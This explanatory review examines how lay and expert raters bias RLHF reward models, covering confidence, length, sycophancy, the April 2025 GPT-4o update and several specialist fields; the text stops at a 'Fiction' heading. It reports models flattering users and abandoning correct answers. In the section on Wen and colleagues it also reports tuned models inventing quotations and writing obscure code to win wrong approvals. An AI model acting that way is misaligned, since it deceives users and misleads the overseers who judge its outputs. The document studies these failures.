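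The researchers think the crowd finished poorly because people could no longer guide the figure once its movements were close to the goal. But training continued for another 310,000 steps after the last labels, with a fixed reward model, so over-optimization may have contributed. The measure also favours the program, whose labels came from the same score the researchers used to judge the result.

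### When the lay user is the right judge

So far the standard has been an expert, a researcher or a true score. Some questions have no standard above the lay user. Coyne's distinction between three rater roles (extension, evidence and authority) helps to identify these questions.

Coyne classes InstructGPT and the summarisation project as extension, in which raters apply the developer's standards. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary as one that was good "according to our judgments". Lay raters can do this work if they can learn the standard, and the developer is entitled to overrule them. Selecting raters for agreement, as Meta did, therefore makes sense in this role.

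When feedback is used as evidence, the right judge depends on the fact in question. Checking a stated dose requires people who know about dosing. Whether readers would find quoted song lyrics offensive is a fact about the community, so a representative group of lay people is the natural source, and a linguistics professor's opinion counts no more than anyone else's.

Giving raters authority goes further, by letting them settle the question. One of Coyne's examples is whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. The winner is a fact, but whether a widely used system should state it is a political choice, and on this view a group representing the public has a better claim to make that choice than a company's staff. The raters need to be a random or representative sample, and the developer has to accept their decision in advance. The contractors at OpenAI and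 Meta could not have filled this role. The companies had selected them partly for agreeing with staff, so their labels can't be presented as the public's view.

Coyne leaves tone and style mainly to the developer, whose product and reputation are at stake, but allows that raters may know better what customers like. The case for relying on lay users is stronger when judging clarity. Beginners can tell whether an explanation makes sense to them, while an expert may find it clear only because they already know the material. Users also know what they meant to ask, whereas a hired rater has to guess.

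A single answer often raises several of these questions. When a patient asks about a painkiller, a pharmacist should judge the dose and the patient can judge whether the explanation is clear, while the advice to see a doctor may be a matter of company policy. A single preference label combines all three judgements. Coyne therefore recommends collecting a separate judgement for each quality from raters suited to it. This costs more, and someone still has to decide how much a clear explanation should count against a small error in the dose. With an overall preference label, each rater makes that decision.

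## What raters judge by when they cannot check the content

Raters have to choose between two answers even when they can't tell which is right. They then go by cues such as how confident an answer sounds, how long and well written it is, or whether it agrees with the person who asked. Relying on these cues is often sensible, because people who know a subject tend to speak about it in more detail and with more confidence. But a cue that works for ordinary writing can stop working once a developer trains a model to produce it.

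### From a rater's guess to a model's habit

Suppose someone with a sore back asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure. One answer says yes, because the two drugs work on different parts of the body and don't interact, and recommends 400 mg three times a day. The other says that ibuprofen may weaken the effect of lisinopril and can strain the kidneys, that paracetamol might be safer, and recommends asking a pharmacist. A pharmacist would know at once that the second answer is correct. A lay rater who doesn't look it up will find the first answer clear and think the second seems reluctant to commit.

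Suppose that, in the Bradley–Terry formula, a confident tone adds 1 point to an answer's score for both raters, while correctness adds 2 points for the pharmacist and none for the lay rater, who can't detect it. The pharmacist then scores the correct but hedged answer 1 point higher than the confident but wrong one and chooses it 73% of the time. The lay rater scores it 1 point lower and chooses it 27% of the time. Collecting more lay labels doesn't help, because lay raters share the error.

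The reward model is trained to predict raters' choices from the text. If lay raters labelled all the pairs, their choices can be predicted from tone but not from correctness, so the reward model learns to score tone. It may have picked up some pharmacology in pretraining, but training on these labels doesn't reinforce the use of that knowledge. Easy prompts can make this worse. If confident answers about capital cities are also usually correct, the reward model will learn to score them partly on their tone, and will do the same with answers about drugs.

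Tuning then produces more of whatever scores well. Suppose the starting model answers such questions correctly 60% of the time and sounds confident in half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones. With the penalty strength β at 1, the exact solution to the RLHF objective raises the share of confident answers from 50% to 73%. Accuracy stays at 60%, but the share of answers that are both confident and wrong grows from 20% to 29%. The same lay raters would prefer the tuned model to the starting one about 55% of the time, and the developer would conclude that it had improved.

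These numbers are only illustrative. The damage in practice depends on how strongly real raters respond to each cue and how much of that response carries over to the tuned model.

### Confidence

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether a confident tone hides errors. Five language models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound authoritative, to sound cautious and unsure, or to use simple or complex language. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the answers, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers were. The researchers checked a sample themselves to estimate the true error rates.

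Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more of them in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without any instruction about tone, while the researchers found fewer, probably because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers acknowledge that their own checks were not strictly unbiased, but carelessness alone would not explain why crowdworkers reported more errors in the answers that had fewer.

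Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality were closely correlated, at 0.68. This doesn't prove that an assertive tone raised the quality ratings, because good answers may also sound more assertive. An earlier experiment in the same paper better shows how raters judge overall quality. Across 900 answers, a refusal to answer lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

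Raters also had trouble judging accuracy separately from other qualities. When the researchers showed crowdworkers an answer that the model had written for a different prompt, the crowdworkers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, although its statements were just as true. They seem to have formed a general impression first and let it influence their ratings of specific qualities. A developer who adds a separate question about accuracy may therefore get ratings that reflect this general impression instead.

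Llama 2 13B, which Meta had tuned on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same rated quality. This is consistent with the idea that training on human preferences makes models more assertive, but the models came from different companies and differed in many ways besides RLHF, so Hosking and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

### Length, grammar and polish

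Researchers can more directly measure what raters care about by damaging one quality of an answer at a time. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write twelve versions of the answers to 40 general questions, then edited them by hand. Some versions were short, some had language mistakes, and some had minor or major factual errors. Wu and Aji collected judgements from 377 crowdworkers, 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, and language models.

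The judgements were summarised as Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Each competitor starts at 1,000, and a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

| Version of the answer | Crowdworkers | Raters with a master's degree | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 |
| Correct, about 100 words, bad grammar | 1015 | 1108 | 771 |
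| Several minor factual errors, about 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 |

By these ratings, crowdworkers would choose the full correct answer over the one with major errors only 59% of the time, compared with 83% for the better-educated group. Crowdworkers also rated the long answer with major errors above the short correct one, which they would choose only 42% of the time, compared with 69% for the other group. Random clicking could explain why the 59% is so close to 50%, but not why crowdworkers preferred the wrong answer to the short correct one.

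The major errors were obvious. One answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga. Wu and Aji had also left out questions that needed specialist knowledge. Many crowdworkers evidently went by surface cues when a careful reading would have been enough, so the problem in this study was partly a lack of effort. The researchers had tried to prevent this by making workers wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice.

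The paper calls the better-educated group experts, but their degrees weren't specifically related to the questions. Most of them were laypeople in the subjects they judged, and the difference between the two human columns reflects education, care or selection rather than subject knowledge. Their ratings are also imprecise because they judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, about 33 for each version, so a gap of several dozen points could be chance.

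Crowdworkers did no better when the researchers asked them to rate accuracy separately from helpfulness and language. For accuracy, they gave short correct answers 963 points and short answers with major errors 955. GPT-4's ratings improved with the same change.

#### How a mild preference for length grows

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced the effect of answer length from the labels to the tuned model. Their clearest results come from WebGPT, a dataset in which people compared long answers to general questions. The longer answer won 55.7% of the time, a mild preference. A reward model trained on these labels responded to length much more strongly. When it scored eight answers to the same question, the average correlation between score and length was 0.72.

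Tuning then raised the average length of an answer from 100 to 230 tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. The researchers sorted answers into groups of similar length and measured how much the score had improved within each group. These improvements accounted for only 2% of the total gain, and the rest came from longer answers.

The reward model seems to have relied on length because length was easy to learn. For most training pairs, it never learned to predict with confidence which answer people had preferred. Its predictions were most confident on pairs where the longer answer had won, and most of its confident errors were predictions that the longer answer would win. The content of the answers also held information about people's choices, but the model learned little of it.

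Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. The resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the policy tuned on the learned reward model. LLM judges made these comparisons, and they may favour length. But picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of the time, so tuning for length must have changed something else that the judges liked.

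The effect was weaker on the two other datasets. Improvements unrelated to length made up 53% of the gain on the dataset whose labels came from upvotes on technical forums, and 27% on the one whose labels came from automatically generated pairs.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested. When users questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When users suggested an incorrect answer, Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27%.

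To find out whether raters encourage this behaviour, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. They then calculated how well each feature predicted the human choice with the others held constant. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest predictors, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

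Those assistants are long out of date, and the analysis did not separate agreement with users who were right, which is simply correct, from agreement with users who were wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) returned to the question, using a language model to assess first whether the user's claim was valid and then where each answer fell on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The model's labels for inappropriate agreement matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 test items.

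The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| Source of the preferences | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena visitors | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment, raters in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

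Raters favoured agreeable answers overall, but only mildly, and often where agreement was appropriate. In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. The worrying exception is Chatbot Arena, where visitors judged answers to their own questions and strongly preferred support for moral or interpersonal claims that the grader considered invalid. Some of these categories may contain little more than 100 pairs, so an individual figure could be off by ten points or more.

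Visitors to Chatbot Arena ask questions for their own purposes, whereas Community Alignment recruits people from several countries to study differences in values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that these arrangements lead people to judge in different roles. A user may be the best judge of whether an explanation is clear, but is a poor judge of whether they behaved badly in a quarrel.

A reward model can also learn the wrong rule from accurate labels. If most of the claims users make in a dataset are true, raters will rightly prefer answers that agree with them. The reward model may then learn to reward agreement in general, even when a user is wrong.

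#### How much comes from preference tuning

Preference labels are probably not the main source of sycophancy in current open models. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three fairly small models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Its three benchmarks measure whether a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, echoes the user's opinions, or flatters the user when giving personal advice.

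The models' sycophancy scores after supervised fine-tuning were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference tuning. Preference tuning raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and left it unchanged or lowered it in the other five. One of the largest increases, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on the opinion benchmark, came during a later stage that used automatically checkable rewards.

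The researchers also measured a pattern of activity inside the models that is associated with sycophancy. In all three model families, the chosen answers in the preference data produced more of this pattern than the rejected ones. The preference labels therefore did favour sycophancy, but the supervised fine-tuning examples produced the pattern to a similar degree and were 7 to 43 times as numerous.

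These results don't rule out a contribution from human raters. Other language models wrote a sizable share of the fine-tuning examples, and those models had themselves been preference-tuned, so some of the sycophancy may come from earlier raters' choices. Yang and colleagues could not trace this influence because the developers of the most capable models don't publish their training data. The comparison is also between stages of training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of non-experts' labels.

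Sycophancy can also increase after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by seven percentage points across 14 models.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, then a model used in ChatGPT, shows what can happen when a developer gives users' approval more influence. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

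OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. On 2 May it gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), writing that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

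OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations made the effect worse. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and gives no measurements, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the clicks. It also says that the clicks are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

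OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Results from automated tests were generally good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, but that trial relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so it was open to the same bias as the new training signal. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because the users' response was positive, a decision it later called wrong.

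The episode shows that even a very large amount of lay feedback can miss a problem that a few trained people notice. Each user saw a pleasant answer to one question, while the testers had spent a long time with the model and were comparing it with a written standard. The testers were specialists in how OpenAI wants its models to behave, so the episode provides little evidence about medical or legal expertise.

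### Higher approval without better answers

OpenAI doesn't say in its account whether GPT-4o's answers became less accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured both accuracy and human approval before and after tuning, on tasks with known answers.

#### The tasks, rewards and judges

The first task used QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset with passages of about 5,000 tokens. For each question, the model chose between a correct answer and a tempting wrong one, and wrote an argument for its choice. The second task used APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. A program counted as correct if it passed every test supplied with the problem. Problems had an average of 34 tests.

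The researchers tuned a 7-billion-parameter model for each task. For reading comprehension, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for programming. They saw that people mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so they instead rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgements, close to the correlation of 0.63 between different people's judgements.

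The judges were skilled. For reading comprehension, the researchers trained 45 people and dropped those who did badly or always agreed with the model. The remaining 35 were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. For programming, they kept 10 of 20 students, all experienced in Python. Judges had three minutes for each argument, with the passage in front of them. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

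#### What changed after tuning

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from similar judgements | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, reward from two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

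The outputs' correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The judges approved more outputs because they accepted more wrong ones. In the first case, their verdicts after tuning were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the tuned version's was more convincing. It included precise statistics and apparent quotations, and the model's arguments no longer drifted towards the other option halfway through. The tuned programming model wrote code that was harder to read, which pushed judges towards testing it instead of following its logic. In one case, its program passed all the judge's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untuned model's program failed the judge's first test but passed 58.3% of the official ones.

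Invented quotations and tangled code appeared, though no lay rater had asked for them, because they helped wrong outputs pass the checks that people, or a substitute for people, made. Optimization can therefore find cues that the developer never thought to look for.

#### What the time limit explains

A typical adult would need about 15 minutes to read one of the passages, so judges with three minutes could only skim it. This explains why more than 40% of their verdicts on the untuned model were wrong, when guessing would give 50%. But the judges had the same three minutes after the model was tuned, so the time limit doesn't explain why they then did worse.

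Other checks support the same conclusion. The first reward model was trained on judgements made without a time limit, yet it produced the largest rise in wrong verdicts. Programming judges spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for actually being correct, judges under the same limits were misled far less often.

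The time limit probably affected the size of the result. Someone with time to read the whole passage can easily expose an invented quotation, and the researchers did not test judges who had an hour. But preference labels often come from people who work quickly, so the limit was not unrealistic.

In training for the reading task, the model received the question and the two options but not the passage. It therefore had little information for finding the right answer, and could raise its score more easily by arguing more persuasively. Some real improvement was possible, since rewarding correctness did make the model more accurate, but the reading results may still exaggerate what happens when a model has the information it needs. The programming model saw the full problem and also misled people, though its reward used no human labels.

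All these models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. A stronger model can raise its score by being right more often, so it depends less on persuading raters, but its errors are likely to be harder to find.

### Controlling for style

A common reply is that developers can measure the influence of style and remove it. They add a term for style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B + γ(s_A − s_B))

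Here s is a measurable feature, such as the number of words, and γ measures how much raters reward it. A developer estimates γ and the scores r together from many comparisons, then uses r alone. The analysis by Sharma and colleagues has the same structure, with 23 features instead of one.

Suppose one model beats another in 62% of comparisons and its answers are 100 words longer on average. If the data show that an extra 100 words adds 0.3 to the log-odds of winning, then length accounts for 0.3 of the first model's lead of 0.49. The remaining 0.19 corresponds to winning 55% of comparisons. Adjusting for length in this way improves a leaderboard, because developers can no longer climb it just by making a model wordier. The adjustment can also show that a gain is genuine. Stiennon and colleagues found that most of the preference for their tuned summaries remained after they controlled for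 length.

The correction can't supply knowledge the raters lacked. In the ibuprofen example, removing the point for confidence leaves the lay rater's scores for the right and wrong answers equal, so the label no longer favours the wrong one.

Singhal and colleagues removed pairs from the training data until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. On WebGPT, this removed the reward model's bias toward length, but its accuracy in predicting people's choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, so it had learned little apart from length. On the technical forum data, accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, so the reward model had learned something else as well. A policy tuned on the reward model from the balanced forum data wrote shorter answers than the starting model and beat the policy from standard tuning in 57% of comparisons. Removing a cue can therefore help when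 the labels also contain information about quality.

After the researchers balanced the data, the correlation between score and length on the automatically generated pairs fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. A reward model can evidently learn to prefer longer answers for reasons other than their winning more often in the training data.

Developers can correct for a feature's influence on ratings only if they have thought to measure that feature. Words and headings are easy to count, but a person or another model has to judge how confident an answer sounds, and that judgement may also be biased. To measure a feature such as "includes an invented but plausible quotation", someone would have to check the quotation, and a rater who did that would no longer need the correction. This limitation matters more in training than on a leaderboard, because tuning pushes the model towards whatever still raises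 the score.

The same feature can also be good in one answer and bad in another. Extra length may be padding or the warning about kidney damage, and a single value of γ treats both the same way. Similarly, a uniform penalty on agreement would teach a model to contradict users who are right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues instead recommend balancing the data separately for valid and invalid claims, which requires someone to decide first which claims are valid.

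### Whether experts are immune

None of these experiments compared lay raters with matched domain experts on answers that differed only in tone or length. The available evidence suggests that skill and care reduce the influence of surface cues but don't eliminate it.

The better-educated raters in the study by Wu and Aji marked answers down for major factual errors far more than crowdworkers did, and they had the weakest overall bias towards longer answers of any group, including the language models. But they rated long answers with several minor errors about as highly as short correct ones, and they tended to favour the answer shown second. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, experienced programmers were harder to mislead than the readers, but they still accepted almost half of the incorrect programs the model wrote after tuning.

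Domain experts are harder to mislead mainly because they can check content with little effort. A pharmacist doesn't have to look up ibuprofen and lisinopril, so the tone of the answer has less influence. But with an obscure drug, or an error in the fourth paragraph of a long answer, the pharmacist has to spend time checking, as anyone else would. A rater paid by the item may skip that check, whatever their qualifications.

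Experts can share the preference for confident answers and still produce much safer labels. In the earlier example, the pharmacist gave a confident tone the same extra point as the lay rater did, but gave 2 points for being correct. If the reward model learned both preferences perfectly, tuning on the pharmacist's labels would raise the share of confident answers to 73%, as before. It would also raise accuracy from 60% to 92%, so confident wrong answers would fall from 20% to 6% of all answers. When a mistake is too subtle for the expert to catch in the time available, the expert can't award the 2 points for correctness, and the label is no better than the lay rater's.

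## Lay and expert ratings in specialist fields

How much an expert's label improves on a lay rater's depends partly on what a rater needs to find the faults in an answer. Anyone can spot a clumsy sentence, but a rater can spot a false claim in a summary only by comparing it with the article, a mistranslation only by reading both languages, and a wrong dose only by knowing the right one or looking it up. General-purpose datasets such as MultiPref mix these cases, while studies of single fields separate them. In some of those studies, lay raters miss faults even when they have everything they need to find them.

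### Summaries of news articles

Lay raters ought to be able to judge summaries, because the article contains everything needed to check them. SummEval, a public benchmark, contains 1,600 summaries that 16 systems generated from 100 news articles. Five Mechanical Turk workers and three experts with a background in summarisation research scored each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Both groups had the same instructions. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement between the crowd's median score and the experts' median, and between each expert and the other two.

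| Criterion | Crowd and experts | One expert and the other two | Summaries the experts scored 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.02 | 0.60 | 49% |
| Consistency | −0.35 | 0.75 | 90% |
| Fluency | −0.39 | 0.57 | 91% |
| Relevance | 0.06 | 0.42 | 69% |

An alpha of 0 is what chance would produce, so the crowd seems to have done worse than chance on consistency and fluency. Part of the explanation may be the way alpha treats scores that are nearly all high. Its formula is

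α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

As with kappa, the same amount of disagreement gives a lower alpha when both raters nearly always choose the same score. If they disagree on 10% of summaries, alpha is 0.80 when each divides the summaries evenly between 4 and 5, but 0.44 when each gives 90% of them a 5 and the rest a 4. A difference in strictness lowers alpha further. If the experts gave every summary a 5 and the crowd gave every summary a 4, alpha would be −1 even though their scores were only one point apart. The experts and the crowd would disagree on every summary, while two scores drawn at random from the combined ratings would differ half the time.

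Fluency ratings showed a similar pattern. The experts' median was 5 for 86% of summaries, while the crowd's most common score was 4. Google's Gemma 3, which Haldar and colleagues tested as an LLM judge, had almost the same alpha as the crowd (−0.38). It usually scored summaries lower than the experts did and matched them exactly on only 13%, but its ranking of the summaries correlated modestly and positively with theirs (0.25). The crowd may likewise have agreed somewhat with the experts about which summaries were better, despite its negative alphas.

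High scores can't explain the result for coherence, because the experts' scores were split about evenly between high and low. A difference in strictness can't fully explain it either. If the experts' scores had a standard deviation of one point and the crowd had scored every summary exactly one point higher than the experts did, alpha would still have been about 0.6, but the crowd's actual alpha was 0.02. Gemma 3 and another LLM judge reached 0.52 and 0.56.

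A more likely cause is that the crowd did not judge coherence separately from the other criteria. Its scores on the four criteria rose and fell together, with an average alpha of 0.45 between criteria, compared with 0.05 for the experts. Haldar and colleagues conclude that the workers came close to scoring a single item four times. Hosking and colleagues saw a similar pattern when crowdworkers marked irrelevant answers as less factual.

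Lack of knowledge does not explain these results well. One article reports that the columnist Paul Merson mocked the footballer Andros Townsend for coming on as a substitute with seven minutes left. A summary of it claimed that Merson was the substitute. The experts gave this summary the lowest score for consistency, and anyone who read both texts carefully could have done the same. The contractors whom Stiennon and colleagues trained to compare summaries of Reddit posts agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. Their task was easier, since they chose between two summaries instead of scoring four qualities, but they had also practised on worked examples.

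Alpha among the three experts was 0.41 in their first round of scoring, lower than the 0.49 among the crowdworkers. The experts' alpha rose to 0.71 after a round of corrections. The expert figures in the table presumably reflect those corrections, so they may overstate how well experts would agree if each scored the summaries only once.

### Translation

Someone who reads only the translation can miss a mistranslation. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, tested how much this affects ratings. At the time, the field's main annual evaluation relied on crowdworkers and a mix of researchers and translators. The study used ten English-to-German translations of one set of news texts and ten Chinese-to-English translations of another, most by machines and a few by people. Crowdworkers and professional translators scored each passage from 0 to 6. A separate group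 of professionals marked individual errors, with 5 penalty points for most major errors, 1 for most minor ones and 0.1 for minor punctuation errors.

For Chinese to English, both groups of professionals ranked the two human translations first and second. The crowdworkers ranked a machine translation first and the human ones second and seventh. Their average scores for all ten translations lay between 4.83 and 5.11, so they barely distinguished the best from the worst. The crowdworkers did better on English to German, where they ranked two ordinary human translations highest. But they ranked a third human translation, in which linguists had reworded an existing one as freely as they could, below two machine translations, while the professionals ranked it above every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues infer that crowdworkers favour literal translations, which are easier to rate.

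Professionals who gave a single score ranked the systems almost the same way as raters who marked individual errors. The choice of raters therefore affected the ranking more than the rating method did. The comparison is not perfectly even, because each passage received three scores from professionals but only one from the crowd. More crowd scores would have reduced random variation but might not have removed a preference for literal wording.

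The error-markers' results suggest why language skills matter so much. In the Chinese–English texts, they classed 69% of accuracy errors as major, but only 11% of fluency errors. A rater must compare the translation with the Chinese to catch most accuracy errors, but can spot fluency errors from the English alone. Someone with weak Chinese will therefore mostly notice the less serious errors. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) reports a similar outcome from an earlier project covering 11 languages, in which crowdworkers scored machine translations higher than professionals did and made very few corrections to them.

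Professionals also disagree with one another. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that agreement between pairs of professional translators in the 2021 data was about 0.58 for English–German and 0.41 for Chinese–English. The harshest of the six Chinese–English raters recorded about 1.8 times as many penalty points per passage as the most lenient.

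Better machine translation has not made the experts' task easier. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, compared three independent rounds of error-marking on long passages from 2023. Alpha for the resulting scores was well below 0.667, a common minimum for even tentative conclusions. They also measured how closely the marked errors matched between rounds using F1, which ranges from 0 for no matches to 1 for a complete match. Even when a one-character overlap counted as a match, F1 was only 0.51. It was 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones. It was 0.10 for identifying passages with no errors, probably because someone can nearly always find a small fault in several paragraphs.

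Almaghout and colleagues point out that as major errors become rarer, the best translation systems increasingly differ in their minor errors. Minor errors therefore matter most in later rounds of tuning, but expert labels are least repeatable on them.

### Emotional support

A reply to someone in distress can feel helpful but do something a counsellor would question, such as agreeing that a friend acted out of malice. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, tested whether lay raters notice such problems. GPT-5.6 answered Reddit posts in its default manner, in the role of a close friend, and in the role of a licensed therapist. The researchers distinguished between soothing (comforting the user), reframing (offering another view of the situation) and endorsing (accepting the user's view of what happened and who was to blame).

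Each of 94 American adults read one post and its three replies, so each of the 90 replies received about three lay ratings. Two clinically trained raters, recruited from a university counselling programme, independently coded 60 of the replies.

| Behaviour | Lay raters with one another (ICC) | Experts with one another (weighted kappa) | Lay average with expert average (weighted kappa) | Expert-confirmed cases the lay majority caught |
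|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 86% |
| Reframing | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 67% |
| Endorsing | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 60% |

The first two columns use different statistics. ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies rather than from differences between raters or from chance. With the weights used here, weighted kappa normally gives a similar value on the same data, so the choice of statistic probably explains little of the gap. The study design may explain more, because both experts coded the same 60 replies, whereas each lay participant saw only three and had little opportunity to learn to use the scale consistently.

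Averaging several lay ratings would make them more reliable. If one rater's reliability is ρ, the average of k raters has a reliability of

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

By this formula, matching the reliability of one expert would take about 11 lay raters on soothing, 7 on reframing and 8 on endorsing. The figure for endorsing is very uncertain because the lay raters' true ICC could be zero, in which case no number of them would be enough. It is also as low as 8 only because the experts agreed so little with each other.

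More raters would not necessarily catch what the lay majority missed. The majority overlooked 12 of the 30 cases of endorsement that both experts confirmed, but it seldom reported endorsement where both experts found none. The pattern was reversed for soothing, which the lay majority reported in 41% of the cases where both experts found none. Lay raters evidently notice warmth easily, sometimes too easily, but often overlook agreement with the user's version of events.

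Participants also rated the friend's and the therapist's replies almost equally helpful overall, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4, even though the friend's replies endorsed more and reframed less. A reward model trained on such ratings would learn little preference for either style.

These results don't show that the lay raters were wrong to like the friend's replies. A person who has been treated badly may deserve agreement, and Chi and colleagues did not measure how the replies affected anyone. The participants were also reading about other people's troubles. With only 30 confirmed cases, the true detection rate for endorsement could be anywhere from 42% to 75%. For endorsement, the lay average agreed with the expert average about as well as the two experts agreed with each other (0.41 and 0.40), though averages tend to agree better than individuals do.

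### Medical and legal advice

Medical answers often lack the facts needed to judge them. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had 300 lay people rate answers to medical questions. Doctors had written some of the answers for an online health service, and a language model had written the rest, which physicians had classed as high or low in accuracy. Participants rated the low-accuracy answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers, and reported a strong tendency to follow the low-accuracy advice.

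If a lay rater finds a wrong answer and a doctor's answer equally good, a label comparing the two carries almost no information about accuracy. The label becomes harmful when the wrong answer is more polished, as in the ibuprofen example. Time and a reliable reference could help, since a lay rater can look up whether two common drugs interact. This works less well when the answer leaves out a possibility, because the rater first has to know that something is missing.

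Lay people are similarly ready to trust legal advice from a model. In *Objection Overruled!* (2025), Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues ran three experiments with 288 people. When participants didn't know where the advice came from, they were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on a lawyer's. When asked to tell the two apart, they did better than chance. The study measured willingness to act, not whether the advice was correct, so it doesn't show that participants chose badly. But it suggests that a layperson's preference label is weak evidence of whether a lawyer would endorse the answer.

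### Code and mathematics

Raters who can't program can read the explanation around code but not the code itself. Programmers can read the code, but often don't read enough of it when they're in a hurry. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, programmers mostly ran two or three simple tests and accepted 48% of the tuned model's incorrect programs.

Running more tests can expose errors that no rater would spot by reading the code. If a bug affects one input in twenty, three random tests will expose it 14% of the time, while 34 tests, the average for the problems in that study, will expose it 83% of the time. Anyone can run the tests without understanding the code, but an expert first has to decide what the program should do and write tests that cover the unusual cases. AI critiques can also point raters to bugs.

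In mathematics too, a lay rater can compare a final number with an answer key but can't tell whether a page of argument proves its conclusion. If the proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, a computer checks every step, so the rater doesn't need to judge the argument. An expert still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, because a correct proof of a slightly different claim will also pass the check. Answer keys and tests can also be wrong, like many of the database queries that Zhu and Kang examined.

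Two correct programs can pass the same tests even though one is easier to read or faster on large inputs. A developer who wants preference labels on such qualities has to ask people.

### Fiction

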